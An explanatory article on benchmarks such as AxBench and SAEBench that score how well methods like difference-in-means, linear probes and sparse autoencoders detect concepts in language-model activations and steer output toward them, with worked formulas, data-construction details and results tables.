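# Benchmarks that score concept detection and concept steering separately: AxBench, SAEBench and their successors

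## What it means to detect a concept and to steer toward it

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. As it works through a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A concept is any property of text that words can name, such as being in French or referring to the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers detect a concept by reading the activations to tell whether it is present in the text. They steer toward a concept by changing the activations while the model is writing, so that its output moves toward that concept.

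Two benchmarks test both uses. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests the same methods on detection and on steering. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) evaluates one family of methods, sparse autoencoders, on eight measures, some of which only read activations while others change them.

### Activations and directions

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a model of moderate size. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Each block adds its output to the token's vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the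 Same Directions*, define the residual-stream vector at a given layer as the token's input vector plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer. This vector, written h below, has several thousand entries in the models they studied.

After the last layer the model compares its final vector with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the probability of a next token y after the text x as

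P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)),

where λ(x) is the final vector, γ(y) is the stored vector of the token, and the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. The better the two line up, the likelier the token. The model samples one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Detection and steering with a single vector both rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in its activation space. Park and colleagues separate three versions of it. The first is that differences such as "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" all lie along a shared line, which represents the concept male/female. The second, about measurement, is that a linear function of the activation predicts the concept. The third, about intervention, is that adding a suitable vector changes the concept in the output without changing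 other concepts. Park and colleagues note that it is not clear in advance how these versions relate.

Unlike male, which has female as its opposite, the Golden Gate Bridge is a concept that is just present or absent. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the formal account to such concepts. The hypothesis also has to allow for far more concepts than there are entries in h. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a very large number of almost perpendicular directions, so a model can use more directions than it has dimensions.

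Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue from a simplified mathematical model that training on next-token prediction by gradient descent favours linear representations, and they confirm some of the model's predictions in LLaMA-2. But Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, regard the hypothesis as a family of distinct claims. They cite days of the week and months, which models represent as circles, so no single direction is enough. A benchmark can leave most of these questions open, because it needs only a candidate direction for each concept and its scores measure how useful that direction is.

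### Reading and writing with one vector

Suppose w is a candidate direction for the Golden Gate Bridge. A detector scores each token by the dot product w · h, where h is the model's hidden state at that token. The score is large when h points along w. To get one score for the whole text, Wu and colleagues take the highest token score, while Sadeghi and Becker use only the last token's score.

To steer, replace h during generation by

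h + αw,

where the number α sets the strength of the push. The model's weights stay as they were. This is activation addition, the simplest steering operation and the standard one in AxBench.

As an example with two entries per activation, let w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and h = (3, 1). The detector's score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Steering with α = 5 changes h to (6, 5) and raises the score by 5, to 7.6. The score would rise by exactly α for any w of length 1, even one picked at random, so a higher detector score after steering is no evidence that the model has moved toward the concept. Whether it has depends on how the later layers respond to the change, which can only be determined by looking at the output.

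The effect of a push at the very end, at λ(x), is easy to calculate. The exponent for each token y changes by α(w · γ(y)), which favors tokens whose stored vectors point along w. But researchers mostly push at a middle layer, and the remaining layers may pass the change on, cancel it or turn it into something else.

The Golden Gate Bridge example comes from an experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder (explained below) to find directions in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The strongest activations of one direction were essentially all on references to the bridge, and it also activated on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several other languages. It activated more weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. When the researchers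 forced its activation to ten times the highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the web page for a 24-hour public demonstration, has milder examples. In one, the steered model was asked how to spend ten dollars and recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll.

The "Golden Gate Bridge feature" detects its concept less cleanly than its name suggests. A forum critique, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. This is compatible with what Templeton and colleagues found, which was that the match between feature and concept weakened at low activations. They also had trouble measuring how reliably the feature fires when a text is about the concept. A list of top examples is not enough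 to measure this, which requires labelled texts, with and without the concept, and a score for how well the detector separates them.

### Three ways to obtain a direction

**Difference-in-means**, or DiffMean, is the simplest. Collect texts that contain the concept and texts that do not, run the model on both sets, and subtract one average activation from the other:

w = (mean of h with the concept) − (mean of h without it).

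For the bridge, w is the difference between the average activations on texts that refer to it and on texts that do not. Wu and colleagues then scale w to length 1 and use the same vector to detect the concept and to steer toward it.

**A linear probe** starts from the same labelled texts but learns w by training a classifier. With the label y equal to 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others, the probe turns an activation into a probability,

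p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

and training adjusts w and the constant b (which some versions leave out) to make the logistic loss small:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

When the concept is present, the loss is about 0.11 if the probe gives p = 0.9 and about 2.3 if it gives p = 0.1. Training adjusts w only to separate the two groups of texts, and the loss doesn't depend on the model's output. A probe will therefore use whatever separates the groups. Park and colleagues give the example of a data set in which French texts are disproportionately about men, where a probe for French could pick up on gender too. Similarly, if all the bridge texts mention San Francisco, a probe for the bridge may be partly a probe for the city. DiffMean has the same problem, because the city also shifts the average.

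**A sparse autoencoder (SAE)** needs no labels. It is a small network that researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent ("feature" in Anthropic's papers). The latent with number i has an encoder vector eᵢ and a decoder vector dᵢ. The encoder computes how active the latent is,

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ),

where ReLU turns negative values into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the active latents:

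ĥ = c + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ,

with c a constant vector. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ,

in which λ is now a fixed number. The first term punishes errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second punishes having much active at once, which pushes most zᵢ to zero. There is a loophole here, because the network could shrink every zᵢ and lengthen every dᵢ to match. Designers close it by fixing the length of dᵢ or, as Templeton and colleagues did, by multiplying each zᵢ in the penalty by that length. Their largest SAE had about 34 million latents. On average fewer than 300 were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the originals.

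Each SAE latent has two vectors. The dot product of the encoder vector eᵢ with h determines whether the latent is active, and the decoder vector dᵢ is what the latent contributes to the rebuilt activation. The loss does not require the two vectors to be equal. Wu and colleagues therefore detect with the encoder vector and steer by adding the decoder vector, whereas with DiffMean or a probe they use one vector for both.

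A latent's label also comes from detection. After training, someone (now usually another language model) reads texts on which the latent is active and writes a short description. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore describes when eᵢ gives a high score, and it was chosen without using the decoder vector, which does the steering. For Claude's bridge latent, the steering effect matched the label, but whether it does for an ordinary latent has to be tested. Karvonen and colleagues also note that nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against.

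Anthropic's experiments steered by clamping, which sets the latent to a chosen value v and keeps everything else in the activation, including the part that the SAE failed to rebuild. The result is h + (v − zᵢ)dᵢ. This differs from plain activation addition only in that the amount added depends on how active the latent already was.

### Scoring a detector: AUROC

Detectors give scores on different scales, and the usual way to compare them is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen text with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Here are five invented texts with invented scores for the bridge:

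| Text | Refers to the bridge? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| We crossed the Golden Gate Bridge at dawn. | yes | 8.1 |
| The ferry to Alcatraz left from San Francisco. | no | 4.0 |
| Fog hid the orange towers above the strait. | yes | 3.4 |
| The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883. | no | 2.2 |
| Beat two eggs into the flour. | no | 0.3 |

Two texts with the concept and three without make six pairs. The dawn text beats all three of its rivals. The fog text beats Brooklyn and the eggs but loses to Alcatraz. That is five pairs out of six, an AUROC of about 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

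AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all doesn't change it. It also needs no threshold, which makes detectors easier to compare, but it can overstate how well a detector would work on ordinary text, where most concepts are rare. Suppose a detector's threshold catches 90% of the texts with the concept and raises a false alarm on 5% of the others. Among 10,000 texts, of which 100 contain the concept, it flags 90 correctly and 495 wrongly, yet its AUROC could still be well above 0.9.

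### Correlation and causal effect

A high AUROC shows that scores along a direction correlate with the concept in the test texts, but not that the model uses the direction when it writes. Templeton and colleagues tested these two claims separately on a second latent, which fires on errors in code. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. They write that this shows only that the latent responds to bugs. They then gave the model a correct program and clamped the latent to three times its highest value, and the model produced an error message. When they gave it a program with a bug and clamped the latent to minus five times its highest value, the model predicted the output that a correct program would have given.

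Those experiments are evidence that the latent affects the output, since the researchers changed only the latent and the output changed with it. But they set the latent to ten times the highest value that text alone produced in their sample, so the experiments don't show how much it affects the output in ordinary use.

Something that detects a concept well may steer toward it poorly, and the reverse can also happen. A probe may separate texts perfectly by using information that the later layers don't use, while a vector that pushes the output strongly toward a concept may be a mediocre detector of it. Sadeghi and Becker likewise note that the best single direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for steering. A benchmark that scores both abilities, on the same concepts and with the same methods, can show how closely they are related.

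### The ordinary ways to control output

Prompting and fine-tuning are alternatives to steering that don't involve interpretability. Prompting, the easier of the two, places an instruction such as "mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer" before the user's request, without directly editing the model's weights or activations. Fine-tuning trains the model further on example responses that contain the concept. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction to it, W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. A related method, low-rank representation fine-tuning (LoReFT), keeps the weights fixed and learns a low-rank edit to the activations.

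Anthropic presented the bridge demonstration as different in kind from prompting and fine-tuning, calling it "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. The edit itself is precise, but its effect was less so, because the steered model brought up the bridge in reply to most queries, relevant or not. Anyone who wants to control a model has to ask whether its answer still addresses the request and whether a prompt would have worked better. Wu and colleagues still give reasons for wanting an alternative to prompting and fine-tuning: jailbreaks can get around both, the results depend on the quality of the training data, and neither method makes clear what has changed inside the model.

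Before 2025, researchers had little basis for settling such comparisons. Wu and colleagues, drawing on two critical reviews from 2024, describe the existing steering benchmarks as covering only a few methods at toy scale. Some used a limited set of tasks, and others made the model continue from a fixed opening phrase. According to Karvonen and colleagues, most papers that proposed a new SAE design reported how accurately it reconstructed activations for a given number of active latents, which can be measured without naming a concept or steering the model.

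## How AxBench builds its data and computes its two scores

AxBench uses language models to write labelled texts for hundreds of concepts. Wu and colleagues, who presented the benchmark at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, give the same training texts to every method that learns from examples. They then score each method's concept detection on a second set of texts, and its steering on the steered model's answers.

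### From a label to a set of texts

AxBench takes its concepts from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes short machine-written descriptions of SAE latents. Wu and colleagues use the descriptions for Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its open Gemma 2 models. Each AxBench concept is therefore the description of one latent.

Suppose the concept is "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, first assigns it to one of three genres (text, code or math), in this case text. The pipeline draws instructions at random from a pool for that genre. Math instructions come from data sets such as GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, according to *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025).

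Next, GPT-4o-mini answers each instruction in a way that includes the concept. If the instruction asks for picnic ideas, the answer might suggest a lawn with a view of the Golden Gate Bridge. Each instruction and its answer form one positive example.

A different model, the one the researchers intend to steer, writes the ordinary negative examples. It answers instructions from the pool, and its prompt mentions no concept. Because the answers are not specific to the bridge, they can serve as negatives for many concepts. Sharing them keeps costs low, and Wu and colleagues estimate that generating a data set costs less than a cent per concept.

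A detector could separate these two groups by reacting to any mention of bridges, so the test texts also include hard negatives. To make them, GPT-4o-mini lists words and phrases related to the concept, keeps those with more than one meaning, and writes a text that uses one of them in a sense unrelated to the concept. For the Golden Gate Bridge, this could be a paragraph about the card game bridge. A detector for the word "bridge" will give that paragraph a high score, but a detector for the landmark should not.

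AxBench labels each text by how it was generated. A text is positive if GPT-4o-mini wrote it with instructions to include the concept, and ordinary negatives are texts that Gemma wrote without such instructions.

Wu and colleagues built this data for layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. They steer the instruction-tuned versions, which Google trained further to follow requests. Each of the four pairs of model and layer is a separate task with its own 500 concepts, and the full collection is called CONCEPT500. Each concept has 144 training examples and about 72 test examples for detection. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026), which uses a ten-concept subset for Gemma-2-9B, breaks the test texts down more exactly into 36 positives, 36 ordinary negatives and two to eight hard negatives per concept. The subset has 768 test texts, so it averages about five hard negatives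 per concept.

### The detection score

Wu and colleagues describe in two ways how they turn a detector's token scores into one score per text. Their definition of the task takes the highest token score, while their account of the experiments refers to a mean over tokens. The choice can change which text ranks higher. Take two invented texts of five tokens each:

| Text | Token scores | Highest | Mean |
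|---|---|---|---|
| One clear mention of the bridge | 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Vaguely about San Francisco throughout | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 |

The text that mentions the bridge ranks first with the maximum and second with the mean. The maximum suits concepts that a single word can express, but a longer text has more tokens and so more chances of a high score by accident. With the mean, one mention counts for less as the text gets longer.

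However the scores are pooled, a concept's detection score is their AUROC, and a method's result is the average over a task's 500 concepts. Each concept has 36 positive texts and about 41 negative ones, so its AUROC summarises nearly 1,500 positive-negative pairs.

The hard negatives have little influence on this number. If the ten-concept subset is typical, they make up about 12% of the negatives (4.8 of 40.8). A detector that separated the positives perfectly from the ordinary negatives but did no better than chance on the hard ones would still get (36 + 0.5 × 4.8) / 40.8, or about 0.94. If it instead ranked every hard negative above every positive, it would get 0.88. *Retrieval is Enough* also reports an AUROC on the hard negatives alone, which better tests whether a detector has found the concept and not just its vocabulary.

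The test set also has a far more even mix of positive and negative examples than ordinary text. Wu and colleagues' published code has a separate mode for rare concepts that uses 100 negatives for each positive. More negatives of the same kind would barely change the AUROC, but they would lower precision, the share of flagged texts that contain the concept.

### The steering score

For each concept, AxBench draws ten instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public dataset for testing chat assistants. The instructions are unrelated to the concept except by chance. The steered model has to follow each instruction while bringing in the concept, for example by mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge when explaining how to remove a coffee stain.

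GPT-4o-mini then gives the answer three scores, each 0, 1 or 2. The concept score c measures how well the answer includes the concept, the instruction score i how well it relates to the request, and the fluency score f how well it reads. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), a later set of tests that reuses the AxBench prompts, calls the instruction score "instruction relevance". That name is more accurate than "instruction following", because an answer about coffee stains can be relevant without being correct.

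The overall score of one answer is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

with the value 0 if any of the three is 0. As *Steering LLMs?* (2026) sets out, an ordinary average then combines the scores of separate answers. The possible outcomes are few:

| Answer to the coffee-stain question | c | i | f | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice, no bridge | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
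| Fluent praise of the bridge, no advice | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Advice and bridge, in broken English | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak on all three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak on concept and advice, reads well | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Good advice, reads well, slight hint of the bridge | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Full marks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An ordinary average would give the third answer 1.33, so a method could earn a respectable score by producing useless text about bridges. The harmonic mean prevents this, and it also gives 0 to a model that ignores the steering. However, averaging the scores across answers hides how often a method fails. No single answer can score between 0 and 1, so two methods that would be quite different to use could both average 0.5. One might produce a perfect answer a quarter of the time and fail otherwise, while the other might produce a weak answer half the time and fail otherwise.

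The steering score depends heavily on the steering factor, which sets how strongly the model is steered. If the factor is too small, the concept doesn't appear, and if it is too large, the answer becomes incoherent. Wu and colleagues therefore try 14 factors. They use five of the ten instructions to choose the factor with the highest average score and the other five to test it. Because the test answers play no part in the choice, a factor that scored well by chance doesn't inflate the reported result.

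Five answers are not many for choosing a factor. If single scores typically vary by about 0.8 around their average, which is plausible when they jump between 0 and 1.5, the average of five is uncertain by about 0.36, so the search will often pick a factor that is somewhat off. Inferring from the design, this should hurt a method more if only a narrow range of factors works for it. The noise matters less over a whole task, since 500 concepts with five test answers each give 2,500 scores per method, but it matters a lot when judging whether a particular concept can be steered. *Steering LLMs?* draws 20 instructions instead and reduces the variance with ten rounds of cross-validation, in which the answers used for choosing the factor and those used for testing are swapped.

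### The methods and what each one optimises

DiffMean, linear probes and SAEs work in AxBench as described above. Most of the other methods also produce a single direction w, but they differ in the criteria it must meet. Below, h_t is the hidden state at token t.

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction in which the hidden states of the positive texts vary most. With h̄ as their average, it chooses the w of length 1 that maximises

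Σ_t (w · (h_t − h̄))².

The negative texts don't appear in this formula, so w need not separate texts with the bridge from those without it. If the picnic answers differ from one another mainly in tone, w will be a direction for tone. The sign of w is arbitrary because w and −w give the same sum.

Linear artificial tomography (LAT) applies the same analysis to differences. It pairs hidden states at random, computes

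δ = (h_s − h_t) / ‖h_s − h_t‖

for each pair, and takes the direction in which these differences vary most. Subtraction removes whatever the two states have in common, and dividing by the length stops a few large differences from dominating. But as with PCA, the formula doesn't contain the labels. LAT finds the concept only if the concept happens to be the main way in which the paired states differ.

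The supervised steering vector (SSV) starts from the output instead. It adds the same vector w to the hidden state at every token and adjusts w until the model finds the positive answers likely. With x as the instruction and y_1, y_2, … as the tokens of the answer, training minimises

loss = −Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}; h → h + w),

where the last part means that the model computes the probability with w added. The model's own weights stay fixed. Afterwards w · h_t serves as the detector, although nothing in the training asked for w to line up with hidden states on bridge texts. SSV is thus the mirror image of a probe, which trains for reading and is then put to use for writing.

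The basic sparse autoencoder method uses the latent whose description supplied the concept, so it needs no training texts. SAE-A uses the same dictionary but computes the AUROC of every latent on the training texts and picks the highest. It uses that latent for both tasks, so it steers with the decoder vector of a latent chosen for detection. Because a dictionary holds thousands of latents and there are only 144 training texts, the chosen latent may rank highest partly because of luck or some accidental property of the texts.

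LoReFT, the low-rank edit to activations mentioned earlier, isn't limited to one direction. It replaces h by

h + Rᵀ(Mh + b − Rh),

where R is a matrix with r rows that are perpendicular to each other and of length 1, M is a matrix of the same shape, and b is a list of r numbers. Rh gives the position of h along the r directions. The edit moves h so that its position along them becomes Mh + b, and it leaves everything perpendicular to them alone. Training uses the same kind of loss as SSV. The edit can therefore depend on what the model is processing, whereas αw is the same push everywhere. Wu and colleagues use LoReFT only for steering, as a baseline alongside full fine-tuning and LoRA.

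Their own method, rank-1 representation fine-tuning (ReFT-r1), trains one vector to read and write at the same time. It first reads every token of a training text:

a_t = ReLU(w · h_t).

It then takes the k largest of these readings, averages them, and adds w to every hidden state with that strength:

h_t → h_t + m w, where m = (1/k) × (sum of the k largest a_t).

Training minimises the language-modelling loss under this change, plus a penalty on all the readings outside the top k:

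loss = −Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}; h → h + m w) + λ Σ_{t not in top k} a_t.

Suppose a text has four tokens, k is 2, and the dot products are 4, 2, 0.2 and −1. The readings are 4, 2, 0.2 and 0. The two largest average to m = 3, so 3w is added to every hidden state, and the penalty is λ × 0.2.

The two tasks now depend on each other. If w doesn't respond to any token in the text, m is 0 and nothing is added, so the first term of the loss can't improve until w responds to something. The penalty grows if w responds to every token. The loss is therefore lowest when w responds strongly to a few tokens and, when added back, makes the answer more likely. Wu and colleagues call this weak supervision because the labels apply to whole texts, and the method has to find the relevant tokens itself. After training, a_t is used for detection and plain activation addition, h + αw, is used for steering.

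Wu and colleagues report that ReFT-r1 is competitive at both concept detection and steering. This means that one vector can do both tasks when it is trained for both. The result is much weaker evidence about vectors trained for only one task, such as a probe or an SSV.

### Shortcuts in the data

The detection test also includes a baseline that does not use the language model. This bag-of-words classifier counts how often each word occurs in a text and learns from the training texts which words go with the concept. It reaches an AUROC of 0.914. A score of 0.9 from a method that reads activations is therefore not enough to show that the model represents anything beyond which words are present.

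The classifier's success has two possible explanations, and we can't distinguish them from the figure alone. One is that the concepts are mostly about words. Neuronpedia's labels often describe a single token or a small group of tokens, and counting words is the right approach for such concepts. If so, we would learn little from the classifier's success about how the methods perform on a concept like dishonesty, which has no fixed vocabulary.

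The other, more troubling explanation is that a detector could learn to recognise which model wrote a text without learning the concept. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, and their styles differ, perhaps in opening phrases or the amount of formatting. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the hard negatives, so a detector that relied only on style would do no better than chance at separating those from the positives. But it would still rank the positives above all the ordinary negatives, and by the calculation above its AUROC would be about 0.94. The detectors in AxBench may not work this way, but the AUROC over all negatives can't rule it out.

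If detectors did pick up style, that would also affect the comparison between the two scores. DiffMean subtracts the average Gemma text from the average bridge text by GPT-4o-mini, so w would contain the difference between the two models' styles along with the concept. This would help in the detection test, where the texts come from the same two models. In the steering test, part of the push would go into making Gemma sound like GPT-4o-mini, which the judge does not reward. A method could then rank high on detection and low on steering because of the data. This is an inference from how the texts were written, and the scores don't show how large the effect is. One way to avoid it would be to have a single model write both kinds of text.

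Two problems can lower the scores of the sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The first affects Gemma-2-2B, where the SAEs were trained on the base model's activations but the benchmark runs the instruction-tuned model. Instruction tuning changes the activations, so some latents may no longer mean what they did. The SAEs for Gemma-2-9B were trained on the instruction-tuned model itself, which makes the comparison at that size fairer. The second problem affects both sizes. The benchmark tests each latent against its written description, so a latent loses points if that description is wrong. DiffMean and the other trained methods avoid this problem because they build their directions from texts that already match the description. The SAEs also have an advantage they wouldn't have with an arbitrary list of concepts, because every concept in AxBench has already been matched to at least one latent.

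*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* finds that steering scores differ considerably between the text, code and math genres, and suggests that a mismatch between training and test instructions is the cause. Methods that learn from examples see math concepts in answers to school word problems, but at test time they have to produce the same concepts in answers to general requests from Alpaca-Eval. A direction may not carry over from the first kind of answer to the second. Prompting involves no training, so the mismatch doesn't affect it in the same way, which may explain part of the gap between prompting and the trained methods. The same work generated additional training data to address the mismatch.

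The procedure also relies on the model's ordinary answers being free of the concept. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) tested a variant in which an outside model edits the target model's answer to add the concept, and found that it failed for behaviours such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and short-sightedness. An ordinary answer may already be sycophantic, in which case the edited and unedited versions don't contrast. In one example, the prompt offered one chocolate cake today or two in two days. Neither version chose an option, and both began by pointing out that a language model can't eat cake. The version that was supposed to be short-sighted then added a remark about instant gratification, while the other added one about the time value of money.

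The original AxBench data has a milder form of this problem. Gemma rarely mentions the Golden Gate Bridge unprompted, so its answers are safe negatives for that concept. But when a label describes something common, such as commas or polite phrases, many of the "negatives" will contain the concept, and a good detector will lose points for correctly detecting it. The design works best for narrow concepts that a writer can insert anywhere and that are otherwise absent, but much of what people would like to control in a model isn't like this.

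### Checks on the judge

GPT-4o-mini provides the ratings used to compute all steering scores. Wu and colleagues compared its ratings with those of people, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports the result. Five participants each rated 30 steered answers from six methods applied to layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was 0.57 between human raters and 0.58 between GPT-4o-mini and the humans.

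The judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but that agreement is only moderate. A correlation of 0.58 means that one set of ratings accounts for about a third of the variance in the other, so a single rating is a weak measure of an answer's quality. Averages over thousands of answers are more reliable if the errors are random, but averaging doesn't correct any consistent preference the judge has for a certain kind of answer.

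*MetaSteer* (2026) notes that steering research often uses the same model to generate the data and evaluate the outputs, which could bias the results. In AxBench, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the positive examples and scores the outputs. SSV, LoReFT and ReFT-r1 are all trained to make those examples more likely. If GPT-4o-mini gives higher scores to text in its own style, these methods would benefit more than DiffMean, though this remains a suspicion. *MetaSteer* also includes a small human check, in which GPT-4o-mini and one annotator scored the same 50 outputs, half of them from AxBench. Their intraclass correlation was about 0.70, where 1 means full agreement.

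The most detailed evidence comes from a different study that used the same 0-to-2 scales, *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026). The researchers rated 1,200 continuations without knowing which model or method had produced them, and compared their ratings with those of a language-model judge. Agreement was sufficient for the concept and for fluency but less satisfactory for instruction following, mainly because the judge was more lenient. In 176 cases the researchers gave a 1, for a weak relation between the instruction and the text, while the judge gave a 2, for a strong relation. Once the researchers took these cases into account, agreement on instruction following came close to that on the other two scales.

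That judge worked on other texts, so the number doesn't transfer directly to AxBench. But if GPT-4o-mini is lenient in the same way, it would give an overall score of 2 to an answer that should get 1.5 because it deserves 1 for instruction following and 2 for the rest. Activation steering probably produces more of these half-relevant answers than prompting does, because strong steering tends to pull the answer away from the request. In that case, leniency would raise the scores of steering methods more than those of prompting, and a stricter judge would place steering further behind.

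## AxBench results: which methods detect and which steer

Most AxBench methods that learn from labelled texts detect concepts well, but few of them steer well. The table gives each method's average score across the four combinations of model and layer that Wu and colleagues tested, along with its lowest and highest scores.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Range | Steering (0 to 2) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
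| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.921–0.955 | 0.239 | 0.158–0.322 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.933–0.946 | 0.098 | 0.091–0.108 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.869–0.966 | 0.543 | 0.401–0.633 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.910–0.943 | 0.894 | 0.698–1.075 |
| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.907–0.924 | 0.157 | 0.132–0.186 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | 0.904–0.931 | – | – |
| SSV | 0.912 | 0.854–0.950 | 0.026 | 0.001–0.072 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.572–0.809 | 0.127 | 0.117–0.134 |
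| SAE | 0.695 | 0.631–0.755 | 0.165 | 0.140–0.191 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.559–0.714 | 0.105 | 0.083–0.128 |
| LoReFT | – | – | 0.741 | 0.701–0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning (Gemma-2-2B only) | – | – | 0.676 | 0.637–0.714 |
| LoRA | – | – | 0.615 | 0.580–0.641 |

Paired t-tests found no significant difference between the top three detectors, DiffMean, the probe and ReFT-r1. Prompting, SAE-A and SSV follow closely, and then scores drop by 0.2 to LAT, the basic SAE method and PCA. None of those last three is trained to separate texts with the concept from texts without it. Wu and colleagues also tested two gradient-based detectors, which train a classifier on the hidden states and trace its prediction back to individual tokens. These scored 0.426 and 0.246, so they tended to rank texts with the concept below texts without it.

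The prompting row combines two procedures. For detection, GPT-4o-mini rates the concept's presence in the text from 0 to 2. For steering, a language model writes the instruction that precedes the user's request.

In AxBench's steering test, each answer scores either 0 or between 1 and 2, so an average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5% of the answers steered with an SAE scored above 0. For DiffMean the limit is about 24%. Prompting's average of 0.894 means that between 45% and 89% of its answers scored above 0. Most single directions therefore scored 0 on the great majority of requests, even at the steering factor that had worked best for the concept.

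The full fine-tuning score is less reliable than the others because Wu and colleagues, to save compute, ran it on only 20 concepts per layer and only on the smaller model. On that model, prompting and LoReFT both average 0.71, full fine-tuning 0.68, LoRA 0.64 and ReFT-r1 0.57, so prompting's clear lead in the table comes from Gemma-2-9B.

### The correlation between the two rankings

Nine methods have a score on both tasks. If we rank them from 1 to 9 on each task and square the differences between the two ranks, the squares sum to 80. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones, is then

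ρ = 1 − (6 × 80) / (9 × (9² − 1)) = 1 − 480/720 ≈ 0.33.

Wu and colleagues don't report this coefficient, which is calculated from their published averages. With only nine methods, it would have to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. It can also change when a single method is removed. The probe ranks second on detection and eighth on steering, which accounts for 36 of the 80 in the sum of squared rank differences. The coefficient would be 0.67 without the probe and 0.29 without prompting, which doesn't use a direction.

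The nine methods are also not independent, because SAE and SAE-A share a dictionary and LAT is a variant of PCA. The coefficient therefore describes this table but is a poor guide to what would happen with other methods. Comparing methods that differ in only one or two respects is more informative.

### Good detectors that steer badly

The probe and DiffMean are the most closely matched methods. Both produce a single unit vector from the same texts, and AxBench uses that vector in the same way for both. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, both have an AUROC of 0.946, but DiffMean's steering score is 0.178 and the probe's is 0.091. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the steering scores are 0.322 and 0.108. Over all four sites, the probe's average steering score is 41% of DiffMean's. Two directions can evidently rank texts equally well and still have quite different effects on the output.

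Part of this gap may come from how AxBench sets steering strength. The multiplier α is the steering factor times the direction's highest activation on the detection test texts. For SAEs, Wu and colleagues take the highest activation from Neuronpedia. If the hidden states reach 40 along the DiffMean direction but only 4 along the probe's, the vector added for the probe is a tenth as long at the same factor. AUROC would not reveal this difference, because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. Trying 14 factors can compensate for some of the difference, but only within the range they cover.

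SAE-A differs from the basic SAE method only in choosing its latent by AUROC instead of by label. This raises detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but does not improve steering, where SAE-A scores 0.157 and the basic method 0.165. SAE-A steers slightly worse at three sites and slightly better at the fourth. Wu and colleagues write that "better classification does not directly lead to better steering".

The 0.917 comes from separate test texts, so luck in picking from thousands of latents can't explain it. The dictionary may usually contain a latent that tracks the concept, while its labels often identify the wrong one. But SAE-A could also have picked latents that respond to GPT-4o-mini's writing style. By the calculation in the previous section, a detector of style alone could reach about 0.94, and its latent would be useless for steering toward the bridge. In either case, the selection doesn't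 use the decoder vector, so another latent in the same dictionary might still steer well.

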